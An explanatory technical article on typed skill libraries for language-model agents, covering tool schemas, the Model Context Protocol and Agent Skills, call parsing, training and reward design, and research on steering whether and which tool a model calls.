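# Typed skill libraries for LLM agents: how models choose a skill, fill in its parameters and learn new skills

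## What is a skill library, and what does a typed skill look like?

A skill library is the set of actions that an AI agent can take. Most such agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model writes its answers one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Because the model can only produce text, an ordinary program called the harness carries out actions such as opening a calendar or sending a message. The harness shows the model the available skills, reads what the model writes, runs the skill it picks and passes back the result. The model and harness together make up the agent.

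A typed skill is one entry in the library. It has a name, a plain-language description, a schema that lists the values the skill needs and the type of each, and a program that carries it out. Developers usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing data in JSON, the text format that most web services use to exchange data. Papers and company manuals usually call a typed skill a "tool" or "function".

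### One request from start to finish

Suppose an assistant looks after one person's calendar and has a library of five typed skills.

| Skill | What it does | Parameters | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_contacts` | Looks up people in the address book | `name` | Full names and ids |
| `find_free_slots` | Finds times on one day when the user and a contact are both free | `date`, `duration_minutes`, `attendee_id` | Start times |
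| `create_event` | Puts an event in the user's calendar | `title`, `date`, `start_time`, `duration_minutes`, `attendee_id` | The id of the event |
| `cancel_event` | Deletes an event | `event_id` | A confirmation |
| `send_message` | Sends a text to one contact | `recipient_id`, `text` | A confirmation |

On Monday 7 December 2026 the user asks for half an hour with Ana Ruiz on Thursday afternoon. The harness sends the model this request along with the five skill definitions. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names `search_contacts` and supplies "Ana Ruiz" as the name. The harness runs the search, adds the result (one match, with the id `c_017`) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. Next the model calls `find_free_slots` and learns that both people are free at 14:00 and 16:30. Its third call makes the booking:

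```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Meeting with Ana Ruiz",
    "date": "2026-12-10",
    "start_time": "14:00",
    "duration_minutes": 30,
    "attendee_id": "c_017"
  }
}
```

The harness runs that call too and returns the new event's id. The model then writes an ordinary sentence to the user, and the harness stops because there are no more calls to run.

*How tool use works*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop, in which the harness keeps running skills and returning results as long as the model's replies end in a tool call. Claude receives a developer's skill only as a schema and the results it returns, never the program behind it. So the model in the calendar example has only what the developer wrote about `create_event` and what it can infer from results. A reply can contain no calls, one or several, and *Function calling*,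 a developer guide from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommends that harnesses allow for all three cases. If the user asks the calendar assistant for a pasta recipe, none of the five skills fits, so the model should call none of them, which researchers call abstention.

*Tools* (2026), the section on typed skills in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard, defines two kinds of error. A call to a skill that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model is less likely to recover from. A call with a date in the past produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, which the harness should show to the model so that it can correct the date and try again.

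The first call returned the id `c_017`, and the model had to copy it into the second and third calls. The protocol's developers recommend this pattern wherever one call depends on an earlier one. The first skill returns an identifier, and the model passes it on as an ordinary argument. In the release post for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), they wrote that this had worked better for them than keeping the state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and carry it between skills. The drawback is that the model has one more value to get right.

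### The schema of `create_event`

Here is the full definition that the harness shows to the model:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Creates one event in the user's own calendar and invites the contact in attendee_id, if the call includes one. Use it only when the user wants a booking and has settled the day. It does not check whether the time is free, so call find_free_slots first. Returns the id of the new event.",
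  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Short title, which the attendee will also see"
      },
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Day of the event as YYYY-MM-DD"
      },
      "start_time": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Start on the 24-hour clock, in the user's time zone, e.g. 14:00"
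      },
      "duration_minutes": {
        "type": "integer",
        "enum": [15, 30, 45, 60, 90],
        "description": "Length of the event in minutes"
      },
      "attendee_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Contact id from search_contacts, e.g. c_017. Omit for an event without a guest"
      }
    },
    "required": ["title", "date", "start_time", "duration_minutes"],
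    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model must reproduce a skill's `name` exactly, because the harness uses it to find the program to run. The field that holds the input schema is called `inputSchema` in the Model Context Protocol, `input_schema` in Anthropic's API and `parameters` in OpenAI's.

The `description` is free text in which the author explains what the skill is for. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks it as by far the most important factor in how well a skill works and recommends at least three or four sentences, covering when to use the skill, when not to use it and what it does not do. In Anthropic's example of a skill that looks up share prices, the poor description is one short sentence, while the good one states which exchanges the skill covers, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, and that the skill returns no other information about the company. Anthropic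 gives no figures to support this advice. OpenAI similarly suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets.

The `type` keyword sets what kind of value a parameter takes. An integer parameter accepts `30` but rejects `"30"`. Checking the type is less useful for dates, because JSON represents a date as a string, and "next Thursday" is also a string. A skill's author could add a pattern that accepts only the form YYYY-MM-DD, which would reject "next Thursday" but still accept the 17th when the user meant the 10th.

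An `enum` is a closed list of permitted values. OpenAI recommends enums to make invalid calls impossible to express. Its example of the problem is a light switch with separate true-or-false parameters, `on` and `off`, which a caller could set to true together. A closed list can also exclude values that users want. If a user asks for forty minutes with Ana, this library doesn't allow it, so the model must round to a permitted length, ask the user or give up.

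`required` lists the parameters that every call must include. Any other property is optional, which is the default in JSON Schema. In the calendar library, `attendee_id` is optional because people also book time for themselves. The last line, `additionalProperties`, makes a validator reject parameters that the schema doesn't define. Without it, a validator would ignore an invented parameter such as `location` and accept the call, and the user might believe that the invitation mentions a room.

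A call that parses and satisfies all these rules is schema-valid. It is semantically correct only if it also names the right skill and has the values the task requires. If the address book had contained two Anas and the model had copied the wrong id, the call above would still have been schema-valid, but the invitation for Thursday would have gone to the wrong Ana.

### A choice, then values

For every call, the model therefore has to pick one skill from a finite list, or none, and fill that skill's parameters with arguments (a parameter is a named slot in the schema, and an argument is the value the model puts there). Either step can fail on its own. The model can call `cancel_event` when the user wanted a booking, or correctly call `create_event` but give the wrong day. The calendar agent has only six options at the first step, counting abstention, while the number of possible event titles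 has no practical limit.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, had already studied a problem of this shape as the parameterised action space. Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, defined an action as a pair (*a*, *x*): a discrete action *a* from a finite set, and a vector *x* of continuous parameters that belongs to that action. Their example was a football-playing robot that can kick with some force towards some point, pass to a position or run at some velocity. In a situation *s* the robot first draws the action and then its parameters, so the probability of the complete action is a product:

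$$\pi(a, x \mid s) = \pi^{d}(a \mid s)\,\pi^{a}(x \mid s)$$

The first factor is the choice of action, and the second is the choice of values for that action's parameters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) trained a neural network on simulated football with four actions, Dash, Turn, Tackle and Kick, each with one or two parameters. Kick, for example, takes a power from 0 to 100 and a direction from −180 to 180 degrees. When shooting at an empty goal, their best agent scored more reliably but more slowly than the hand-coded program that had won the 2012 RoboCup, a robot football competition.

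The product formula also applies to the calendar agent, but the agent's arguments are mostly text, names and dates, while the footballers' were all numbers. The football network had one output for each of its four actions, so adding a fifth would have meant changing the network. A language model takes its library as text, so a request can include a skill the model has never seen before.

### The other meaning of "skill"

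Since late 2025 the word has had a second sense, which comes from a format that Anthropic introduced as Agent Skills. A skill of this kind is a folder with a file called SKILL.md inside, containing written instructions for a type of task. "Instruction skill" is a convenient name for it. Under Agent Skills' *Specification* the file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, and after that the author may write anything in any form. For the calendar assistant it might look like this:

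```markdown
---
name: team-meetings
description: House rules for meetings with colleagues. Use when the user wants to book or cancel one.
---
Offer morning slots first. Never book after 15:00 on a Friday.
Keep to 30 minutes unless the user asks for longer.
After booking, send the attendee a one-line agenda.
```

An agent that follows this file still does the booking by calling `find_free_slots`, `create_event` and `send_message`. The instructions affect which typed skills it calls, in what order and with what values. At first the agent sees only the name and description, and it opens the rest of the file when a task seems to need it.

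The practical difference is that a harness can check a typed skill's arguments against the schema before anything runs. An instruction skill has no parameters to check, so someone has to read the calendar afterwards to find out whether the agent kept Friday afternoon clear. The distinction is slightly less clear when an instruction skill's folder includes scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes an instruction skill for PDF documents with a Python script that extracts every field from a form. Claude can run the script without reading either the script or the document. The script takes inputs much as a typed skill does, but the format has no field for declaring their types. Learned skills, which an agent writes from its own experience and stores for reuse, can be either programs or written instructions.

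### Where the terms and formats came from

Typed skills in their present form date from 13 June 2023, when OpenAI added function calling to its API. Developers could now describe functions in JSON Schema. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company had fine-tuned two of its models to detect when a request called for a function and to respond with JSON that matched the function's signature. For example, the model would turn a request to email Anya about coffee into a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. OpenAI's current guide treats a function as one kind of tool, and "tool" is the usual term elsewhere.

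Each developer still had to connect each data source by hand. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 to replace those one-off connections, as it explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). An MCP server is a program that offers typed skills. It returns their definitions in response to a `tools/list` message and runs one of them in response to a `tools/call` message. If the calendar library were on an MCP server, any harness that supports the protocol could use it.

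The protocol's November 2025 version made the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema the default, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The version of 28 July 2026 then let skill authors use almost all of that edition. According to the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the schema for a skill's inputs must still describe an object at the top level, but inside it authors may now combine alternatives, refer to shared definitions and write conditional rules. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* illustrates the benefit with a bank transfer that needs an approval code above 10,000 dollars. In the older style, the author could only mention the code in a description. With an if-then rule in the newer schema, a validator rejects a large transfer without the code before it reaches the bank's ledger, and the agent learns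 which field to supply. The ledger records no illegal transfer in either case, but the rule makes the call fail earlier and more clearly. In the calendar library, a similar rule could make `attendee_id` compulsory for any event longer than an hour.

MCP has spread quickly. On the day of the July release, its developers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the official software kits, and more than a billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python kits. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic gave a more cautious figure of over 400 million a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, and counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated build systems download the kits repeatedly, so downloads are a better measure of growth than of how many people use MCP.

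Agent Skills followed a similar course in about a year. Anthropic launched them on 16 October 2025, published the format as an open standard on 18 December, and transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026. Anthropic had set up the foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and had already given it MCP. By the time of the transfer, more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reported one million skills published and nearly 280 million installed. In *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, Jones explains that the million comes from a single public registry, skills.sh, over seven months, and that the larger number counts installations, so it includes a popular skill many times. A public registry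 also excludes the instruction skills that companies keep private. Jones reports that Block's engineers share hundreds through an internal marketplace.

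## How does a language model turn a schema into a call?

The harness writes the skill definitions into the prompt as text, then searches the model's answer for a call. Both steps rely on a format the model learned in training.

In the earlier calendar assistant example, the user writes on Monday 7 December 2026, "Set up half an hour with Leo next Tuesday afternoon". The model is Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released with open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

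### Writing the prompt

A chat model usually comes with a chat template, a short script that joins messages and skill definitions into one string. Between the pieces, the template puts control tokens, which don't stand for ordinary text but mark things like the start of a message. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes the template for Qwen3. For this request, the resulting prompt would contain these parts, in order.

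| Part of the prompt | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions | Template |
| The heading "Tools" and a sentence that permits one or more calls | Template |
| The five skill definitions in JSON, between an opening and a closing tag | Calendar library |
| An instruction to write each call as a JSON object with a name and arguments, between another pair of tags | Template |
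| A marker that closes the system message and one that opens the user's message | Template |
| "Set up half an hour with Leo next Tuesday afternoon. Current date: Monday 7 December 2026" | User, with the date from the harness |
| A marker that closes the user's message and one that opens the model's reply | Template |

The harness adds the date because the model has no clock. The weather example in Qwen's function-calling guide includes the date in the same place. OpenAI also inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax its models were trained on, and bills customers for them as input tokens.

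Developers rarely assemble this string by hand. According to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a developer can give the company's Transformers library either a JSON schema or a Python function, and the library builds a function's schema from its type hints and comments. Google, which publishes the open-weight Gemma models, warns that this conversion can lose information. If a function takes a custom settings object, the automatic schema may describe it only as "object", so the model has no information about which fields go inside.

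### Reading the reply

Qwen3's reply starts either with a marker that opens a tool call or with ordinary text. For the calendar request it should start with the marker, followed by this:

```json
{"name": "search_contacts", "arguments": {"name": "Leo"}}
```

A closing marker ends the call. The model writes from left to right, so it chooses the skill's name before it writes any argument, and every later token depends on that name.

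A parser in the harness then finds the markers and reads the JSON between them. Each family of models needs its own parser. Gemma 4 would write `call:search_contacts{name:Leo}`, with a special token on each side of "Leo" in place of quotation marks. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, these tokens prevent a comma or a brace inside the value from breaking the structure of the call. Llama 4 writes a Python list. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists more than a dozen formats, and even Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 differ, since the newer model uses XML. If a developer upgrades the model but keeps the old parser, calls may turn up as plain text.

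The parser can also introduce errors. Google's demonstration parser for Gemma 4 converts any value that looks like a number into a number, even if the model marked it as a string, so a contact id of "017" would reach the calendar program as 17. Google tells developers to validate names and arguments before running anything, and to keep a fixed list of permitted functions because the sample code runs whatever function the model names. The model's text may also be faulty. By default, vLLM, a popular program for running open models, lets the model write freely and extracts calls from the raw text, so the arguments may break the schema, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate the schema.

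Suppose the call parses and the address book has one Leo, with the id `c_031`. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the conversation. Qwen3's template formats results as a special kind of user message, while Gemma 4's places them inside the model's turn. The harness then renders the whole conversation again, with the schemas still at the top, and the loop continues as it did for Ana Ruiz, with calls to `find_free_slots` and `create_event`.

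### The probability of a correct call

The formula for the football robots had two factors, one for the action and one for its values. A language model can also decline to act, so the probability of a correct call has three:

$$P(\text{correct call}) = P(\text{call}) \times P(\text{name} \mid \text{call}) \times P(\text{arguments} \mid \text{name})$$

All three also depend on the prompt. Here is the formula applied to the booking with Leo, with invented numbers.

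| Correct next call | P(call) | P(name given call) | P(arguments given name) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_contacts` | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| `find_free_slots` | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| `create_event` | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The most likely first mistake is to skip the lookup and call `create_event` with a made-up id. In the call to `find_free_slots`, the model may get the date wrong, because someone who says "next Tuesday" on a Monday probably means the 15th but could mean the next day, the 8th. Before booking, the model might ask which of two free times the user prefers, which lowers P(call), although many users would welcome the question. If each probability assumes that the earlier calls were right, the whole booking succeeds about 60% of the time.

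For `find_free_slots`, improving the arguments would help more than improving the choice of skill. A perfect choice of skill would raise the row only from 0.77 to 0.79, while raising the argument factor from 0.80 to 0.95 would bring it to 0.91.

The argument factor is itself a product of one probability per token. The braces and parameter names are nearly certain, so almost all the uncertainty about the date is in the tokens for the day. For a free-text parameter such as `title`, the factor is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable values, because "Meeting with Leo" and "Leo catch-up" would both do. A harness that always takes the most probable token would get the 15th every time on this request, despite the 0.80, but it would make errors on other requests where the wrong reading was slightly more probable.

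Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that P(call), the probability that the model makes a call, is easy to measure in Qwen3. If the model makes a call without reasoning first, its first token is the marker that opens the call, so the probability of that token is P(call). On a set of coding tasks, P(call) averaged 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests to discuss or analyse the code.

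### How models learned to call

A model learns to write calls from training text that contains them. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Toolformer* that a model could produce much of that text itself. Their model inserted possible calls to tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar into ordinary documents. The researchers ran the calls, kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the documents with those calls included. This method needed very few human-written examples, but the set of tools was fixed at training time, and Toolformer couldn't use the result of one call as the input to another.

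Patil and colleagues (2023) went further in preparing a model for unfamiliar skills. They trained *Gorilla* to write calls to about 1,600 machine-learning programs, and put retrieved documentation in some of the training prompts so that the model would learn to follow documentation that had changed. For *ToolLLM*, Qin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 16,000 real web services. They had ChatGPT write user requests for these services and search for sequences of calls that satisfied each request, then trained an open model on the sequences that worked.

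Real services change, fail and limit traffic. According to *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), later projects moved to simulated services and synthetic conversations to avoid depending on real ones.

### Building the data

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM builds such conversations and checks them by running their skill calls. The team wrote 20 MCP servers with 343 skills in total, including a calendar server with 17. A language model first examines each pair of skills on a server and marks where the output of one supplies an input of the other, as `search_contacts` does for `create_event`. The pipeline joins these links into chains of two to five skills, then queries the running server for real names and ids, so that a synthetic request mentions a contact who is in the address book. A teacher model, Gemma 4 with 31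 billion parameters, then writes the user's requests and the assistant's replies, while the server runs every call.

To make some conversations harder, the pipeline adds three to eight unrelated skills in 40% of cases. In 30%, it deletes enum lists from the schemas, so the model has to infer the permitted values from the descriptions. It also hides skills that a request needs, so the right response is to ask a clarifying question or make no call. Finally, it resets the server, replays each conversation and discards those in which more than 30% of the calls produce errors. The finished set had 13,517 examples, including 1,122 abstention examples from existing public data.

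### Scoring the calls

There are two main ways to train on such data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reference calls. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each request, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared the two on public data. Their recipe used six Qwen3 models and three datasets, the largest of which, xLAM, had 56,443 training examples. For reinforcement learning, each reply with at least one reference call earned

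$$R = \max(0,\; 0.2F + 0.3N + 0.5A - 0.1E)$$

*F* is 1 if the output parses; otherwise the whole reward is 0. *N* is the share of reference calls for which the model named the right skill, *A* is the share of correct arguments within those matched calls, and *E* is the number of extra calls. When the right response is to make no call, the reward is 1 for abstaining and 0 for any call.

Under this formula, a call to `find_free_slots` with the 8th instead of the 15th has two of its three arguments right and scores 0.83, which is generous for a call that checks the wrong day. Calling `create_event` instead scores only 0.2, because arguments count only when the skill name is right. *MATCH* (2026) argues for the same kind of rule, because without it a model gets partial credit for arguments attached to the wrong skill. An all-or-nothing reward would avoid both problems, but a weak model would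 score zero on most attempts and get little to learn from.

Laskar and colleagues counted a test example as correct only if the model reproduced every reference call. On xLAM's 1,000 test examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 75.3% before training, 84.4% after reinforcement learning and 87.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also did best in 15 of the 18 comparisons that used the same dataset for training and testing. Most of the gain did not carry over to other datasets. On a second dataset, ToolACE, the same supervised model went from 27.6% to 26.8%. xLAM has no examples where the right answer is to make no call, whereas 73% of the examples in the third dataset, Glaive, are of that kind. When training and test data came from different datasets, reinforcement learning did best in 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over supervised fine-tuning was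 under one point.

Supervised training worked much worse for Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM. On τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer over a whole conversation, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 25.8 to 11.5 after supervised fine-tuning on their data, but rose to 29.3 after reinforcement learning on the same data. The results probably differ partly because the tests are different. xLAM compares a single reply with a reference, while τ²-bench requires the agent to recover from its own mistakes. The type of supervised training may also matter. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model, its xLAM score was 80.4% instead of 88.0%.

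IBM's reward has five parts, which check whether the calls run, whether they complete the required steps in order, whether there are too many, whether the names are right and whether the argument values are right. The limit on the number of calls matters because rewarding a model for covering every step encourages it to make extra calls in the hope of hitting a required one. For the three calls in Leo's booking, the formula would allow five before any penalty. When the team removed the parts one at a time while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its score on a multi-step benchmark fell by as much as 6.0 points from 29.0. But replacing the teacher model changed the same score by 6.4 points, which the researchers describe as noise, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain.

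A poorly matched reward can do far more damage than that. *TIER* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 1,240 examples with different rewards. A reward from an earlier project, ToolRL, lowered the overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from 64.3 to 37.3. On requests that no available skill could satisfy, the score fell from 79.1% to 0.8% because the model had learned to call something almost every time, which is a failure in the first factor of the product. With *TIER*'s own reward, the overall score rose from 64.3 to 68.9.

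### Several calls in one reply

When a reply contains several calls, Qwen3 puts each one between its own pair of markers. The harness runs them all and returns the results together. For example, when asked about the weather in San Francisco now and tomorrow, Qwen3 calls two skills in one reply. This avoids an extra round trip through the model, but it works only when no call depends on another's result. The assistant can't look up Leo and book a meeting with him in the same reply, because the booking requires his id. If the user wanted to meet Leo and Ana separately, the assistant could look up both at once.

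A model has to learn which calls depend on each other and which are independent. To create training examples of dependent calls, Liang and colleagues have a model generate one step at a time and require each later step to use a concrete value from an earlier result. For independent calls, they generate the request and all its calls together.

Reinforcement learning can also remove a model's ability to make several calls in one reply. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian-language model trained in an environment that returned a result after every call. The model's scores on two tests of parallel calling fell from 69.5 and 80.0 to 0.5 each, while its score rose from 86.8 to 94.5 on single calls and from 34.0 to 58.0 on multi-turn tasks. In 95 of the 96 parallel-calling cases examined, the model made the missing call in its next reply. For a user, this would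 mostly mean a slower assistant, but the benchmark counted nearly every such case as a failure.

### Reasoning before the call

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, between markers that tell the harness to keep it apart from the reply. The opening marker of a call is then no longer the first token, and every factor in the product depends on the reasoning *r* as well as the prompt *x*. Because the model could reason in many ways, the probability of a particular complete call *c* becomes a sum over them:

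$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, r)$$

Once the model has written "next Tuesday is 15 December" in its reasoning, it will almost certainly use that date in the call. It is just as likely to carry over a wrong conclusion.

Google states that reasoning significantly improves the accuracy of Gemma 4's calls but gives no figures. Qwen's function-calling guide shows the weather request with reasoning on and off, and the model makes the same two calls with the same arguments each time. With reasoning on, it first works through the place name and calculates that the day after 30 September 2024 is 1 October, which only adds tokens on a request this easy.

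Google tells developers to strip the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation but to keep it between the calls of a single turn, and OpenAI requires them to send it back along with the call results. In Leo's booking, this means the model still has the calculated date when it moves from `find_free_slots` to `create_event`. Otherwise it would have to interpret "next Tuesday" again and might settle on the 8th. Qwen advises against older formats such as ReAct, in which the harness stops the model and runs a tool when a particular word appears in its text, because a reasoning model may write that word while it is still thinking.

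## How does a model decide whether to act, and which skill to use?

When the library is small, the harness puts every schema in the prompt, so the model sees all its options when it chooses. A library of thousands of skills needs a search step first. The model's choice determines the first two factors of the product formula.

### Scoring every skill in a list

Language models chose from lists of skills before function calling existed. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a Google system in which a language model directed a one-armed kitchen robot. The team defined 551 skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge" and a trained program that moves the robot. Given an instruction *i* and a situation *s*, SayCan scores every skill π by multiplying two probabilities:

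$$\text{score}(\pi) = p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

SayCan scores each skill using two probabilities. The first is the probability that the language model, PaLM, gives to the skill's label $\ell_\pi$ as the next step of a written plan. The second is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, then SayCan adds that skill's label to the plan and scores the skills again, until "done" has the highest score.

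Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the robot has three skills. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Skill | Language model | Robot can do it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | **0.36** |
| 1 | Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Pick up the sponge | 0.85 | 0.80 | **0.68** |
| 2 | Find a sponge | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
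| 2 | Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

At step 1, the language model alone would have chosen the skill of picking up a sponge, though no sponge was there. Once the robot has found a sponge, the same skill is both sensible and possible.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the team removed the robot's estimate and picked the label with the highest language score, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest on the 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where the share fell from 64% to 18%.

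The researchers also let PaLM write each step freely and then matched its text to the most similar skill label, and 74% of the resulting plans were correct. This was better than scoring by language alone, so SayCan's advantage seems to have come from the robot's estimate rather than the language scoring.

Today's models also generate, writing the name of a skill token by token. This takes less compute than evaluating every label at every step, and it leaves room for parameters. SayCan's skills took no parameters, so "pick up the apple" and "pick up the coke can" were separate entries, and seven families of skills and 17 objects grew into hundreds. Listing every combination wouldn't work for `create_event`, because its title is free text. But a model that writes freely can name a skill that doesn't exist, which SayCan can't do. The calendar assistant also has nothing like the robot's estimate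 of whether a skill will succeed. It finds out that a time is taken only by calling `find_free_slots` or by double-booking someone.

### Whether to make a call

Gong and colleagues, who measured P(call) from the first token of Qwen3's reply, also looked for what controls that token inside the model. They built pairs of coding requests that differ only in one verb. For example, one request asks the model to "write" a function and the other asks it to "discuss" the function. Other pairs use verbs such as "save" and "review". Both prompts in a pair offer the same single skill, which writes a file. Qwen3-8B starts a call for "write" and answers in text for "discuss". The team kept only the 500 pairs in which the swap had this effect, so the results show that one verb can flip the decision, but not how often it does.

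For each token, the model holds a hidden state, a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. The researchers ran a "discuss" request and, at a single layer, replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token with the state from the matching "write" request. At layer 24 this was enough to make the model open a call on all 200 pairs that they had set aside for testing. They then averaged the difference between the two states over the other 300 pairs:

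$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}} - h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

They call the result the tool-call vector. Adding it at layer 24 raised the share of "discuss" requests that produced a call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the share for "write" requests from 100% to 0%. In a separate check, adding a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of "discuss" requests, so the vector's direction matters much more than its length.

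The evidence suggests that the model calls a skill by default and some requests suppress the call, rather than a verb like "write" triggering it. The fixed part of the prompt contains general instructions, the skill's schema, and a template that shows how to write a call. The researchers removed pieces of this fixed part and measured P(call) again.

| Fixed part of the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss |
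|---|---|---|
| All three pieces | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the schema | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Without the format template | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With only the format template, the model opened a call almost every time, even though the prompt described no skill to call. The schema makes the model respond to the wording of the request. (The near-zero row counts only the special marker, so it would miss a call written in another form.) The model also needs a task before it opens a call by default, since empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls.

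To find what suppresses the default, the team broke the computation in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 small components, called features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. Requests to discuss code activated features that oppose the tool-call vector, while requests to write code mostly left the default unchanged. Switching off the five features that opposed the vector most strongly raised the call rate on "discuss" requests from 0% to 25.5%. This supports the idea that these features suppress the default, but most "discuss" requests still got a text answer, so the suppression must be spread over many more features.

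The researchers derived the vector from short, filtered coding prompts, then tested whether it worked elsewhere by applying it unchanged to customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. These conversations were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 skills. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the 199 calls that Qwen3-8B would otherwise have made, and adding it turned 70.0% of 200 text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5% of the calls and none of the text replies. So the vector still has a strong effect in long conversations, but the model made nearly two-thirds of the calls even after it was subtracted.

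The same procedure found such a vector in all seven models the team tried, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, but its effect on real conversations varied widely. In Qwen3-14B, subtracting the vector suppressed 97.0% of calls. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting it suppressed 88.4% of calls, but adding it produced calls on only 7.5% of text turns. These experiments measure only whether the model starts a call, not whether the call names a suitable skill or helps the user.

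Calling tools by default is wasteful when the model could have answered by itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that several models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks, some simple enough to answer directly. It also reports that prompts discouraging calls reduced them everywhere, including on hard tasks that needed them, and that asking models to reason first had a similar side effect. Newer commercial models also misjudge when to call tools. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that on the Berkeley leaderboard's tasks, GPT-5.5 did not fully separate calls that helped from calls that made no difference or did harm. It also found that a model's own judgement of whether it needs a tool can change with small variations in prompt format.

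Changing the hidden state may be more selective than changing the prompt. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a single direction in Qwen3-4B's hidden state that raises or lowers how often the model calls a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter. The model almost never searched on questions that it answered correctly only 29% of the time unaided. When the researchers steered it to call tools more often, most of the new searches were for questions about little-known subjects, which were the ones it couldn't answer.

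Developers who use a commercial model have a blunter control, such as OpenAI's `tool_choice` setting, which can forbid calls (`none`), leave the decision to the model (`auto`), require at least one call (`required`) or require a particular skill. In the product formula, `required` fixes P(call) at 1. This suits steps where some call is always right, but it would make the calendar assistant call one of its five skills even when a user asked for a pasta recipe.

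### Which skill the model names

Once a model starts a call, it has to name a skill. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to read that choice from the hidden state before the model writes anything. For each skill, they took two or three example requests, such as "Book lunch with Ana on Friday" for `create_event`, and averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token. They call this average a tool vector. To predict which skill a new request needs, they picked the tool vector closest to the request's hidden state.

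The same vectors can change the choice. To move the model from skill *a* to skill *b*, the researchers added a multiple α of the difference between the two tool vectors to the hidden state *h*:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

The test used 15 made-up skills, which give 210 ordered pairs. With the change, eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the target skill's full name in 56–78% of pairs. Without it, they did so in at most 1%, and random vectors of matching length switched at most three pairs. Most targets didn't suit the request, so the figures measure control over the name, and a switched call was usually wrong.

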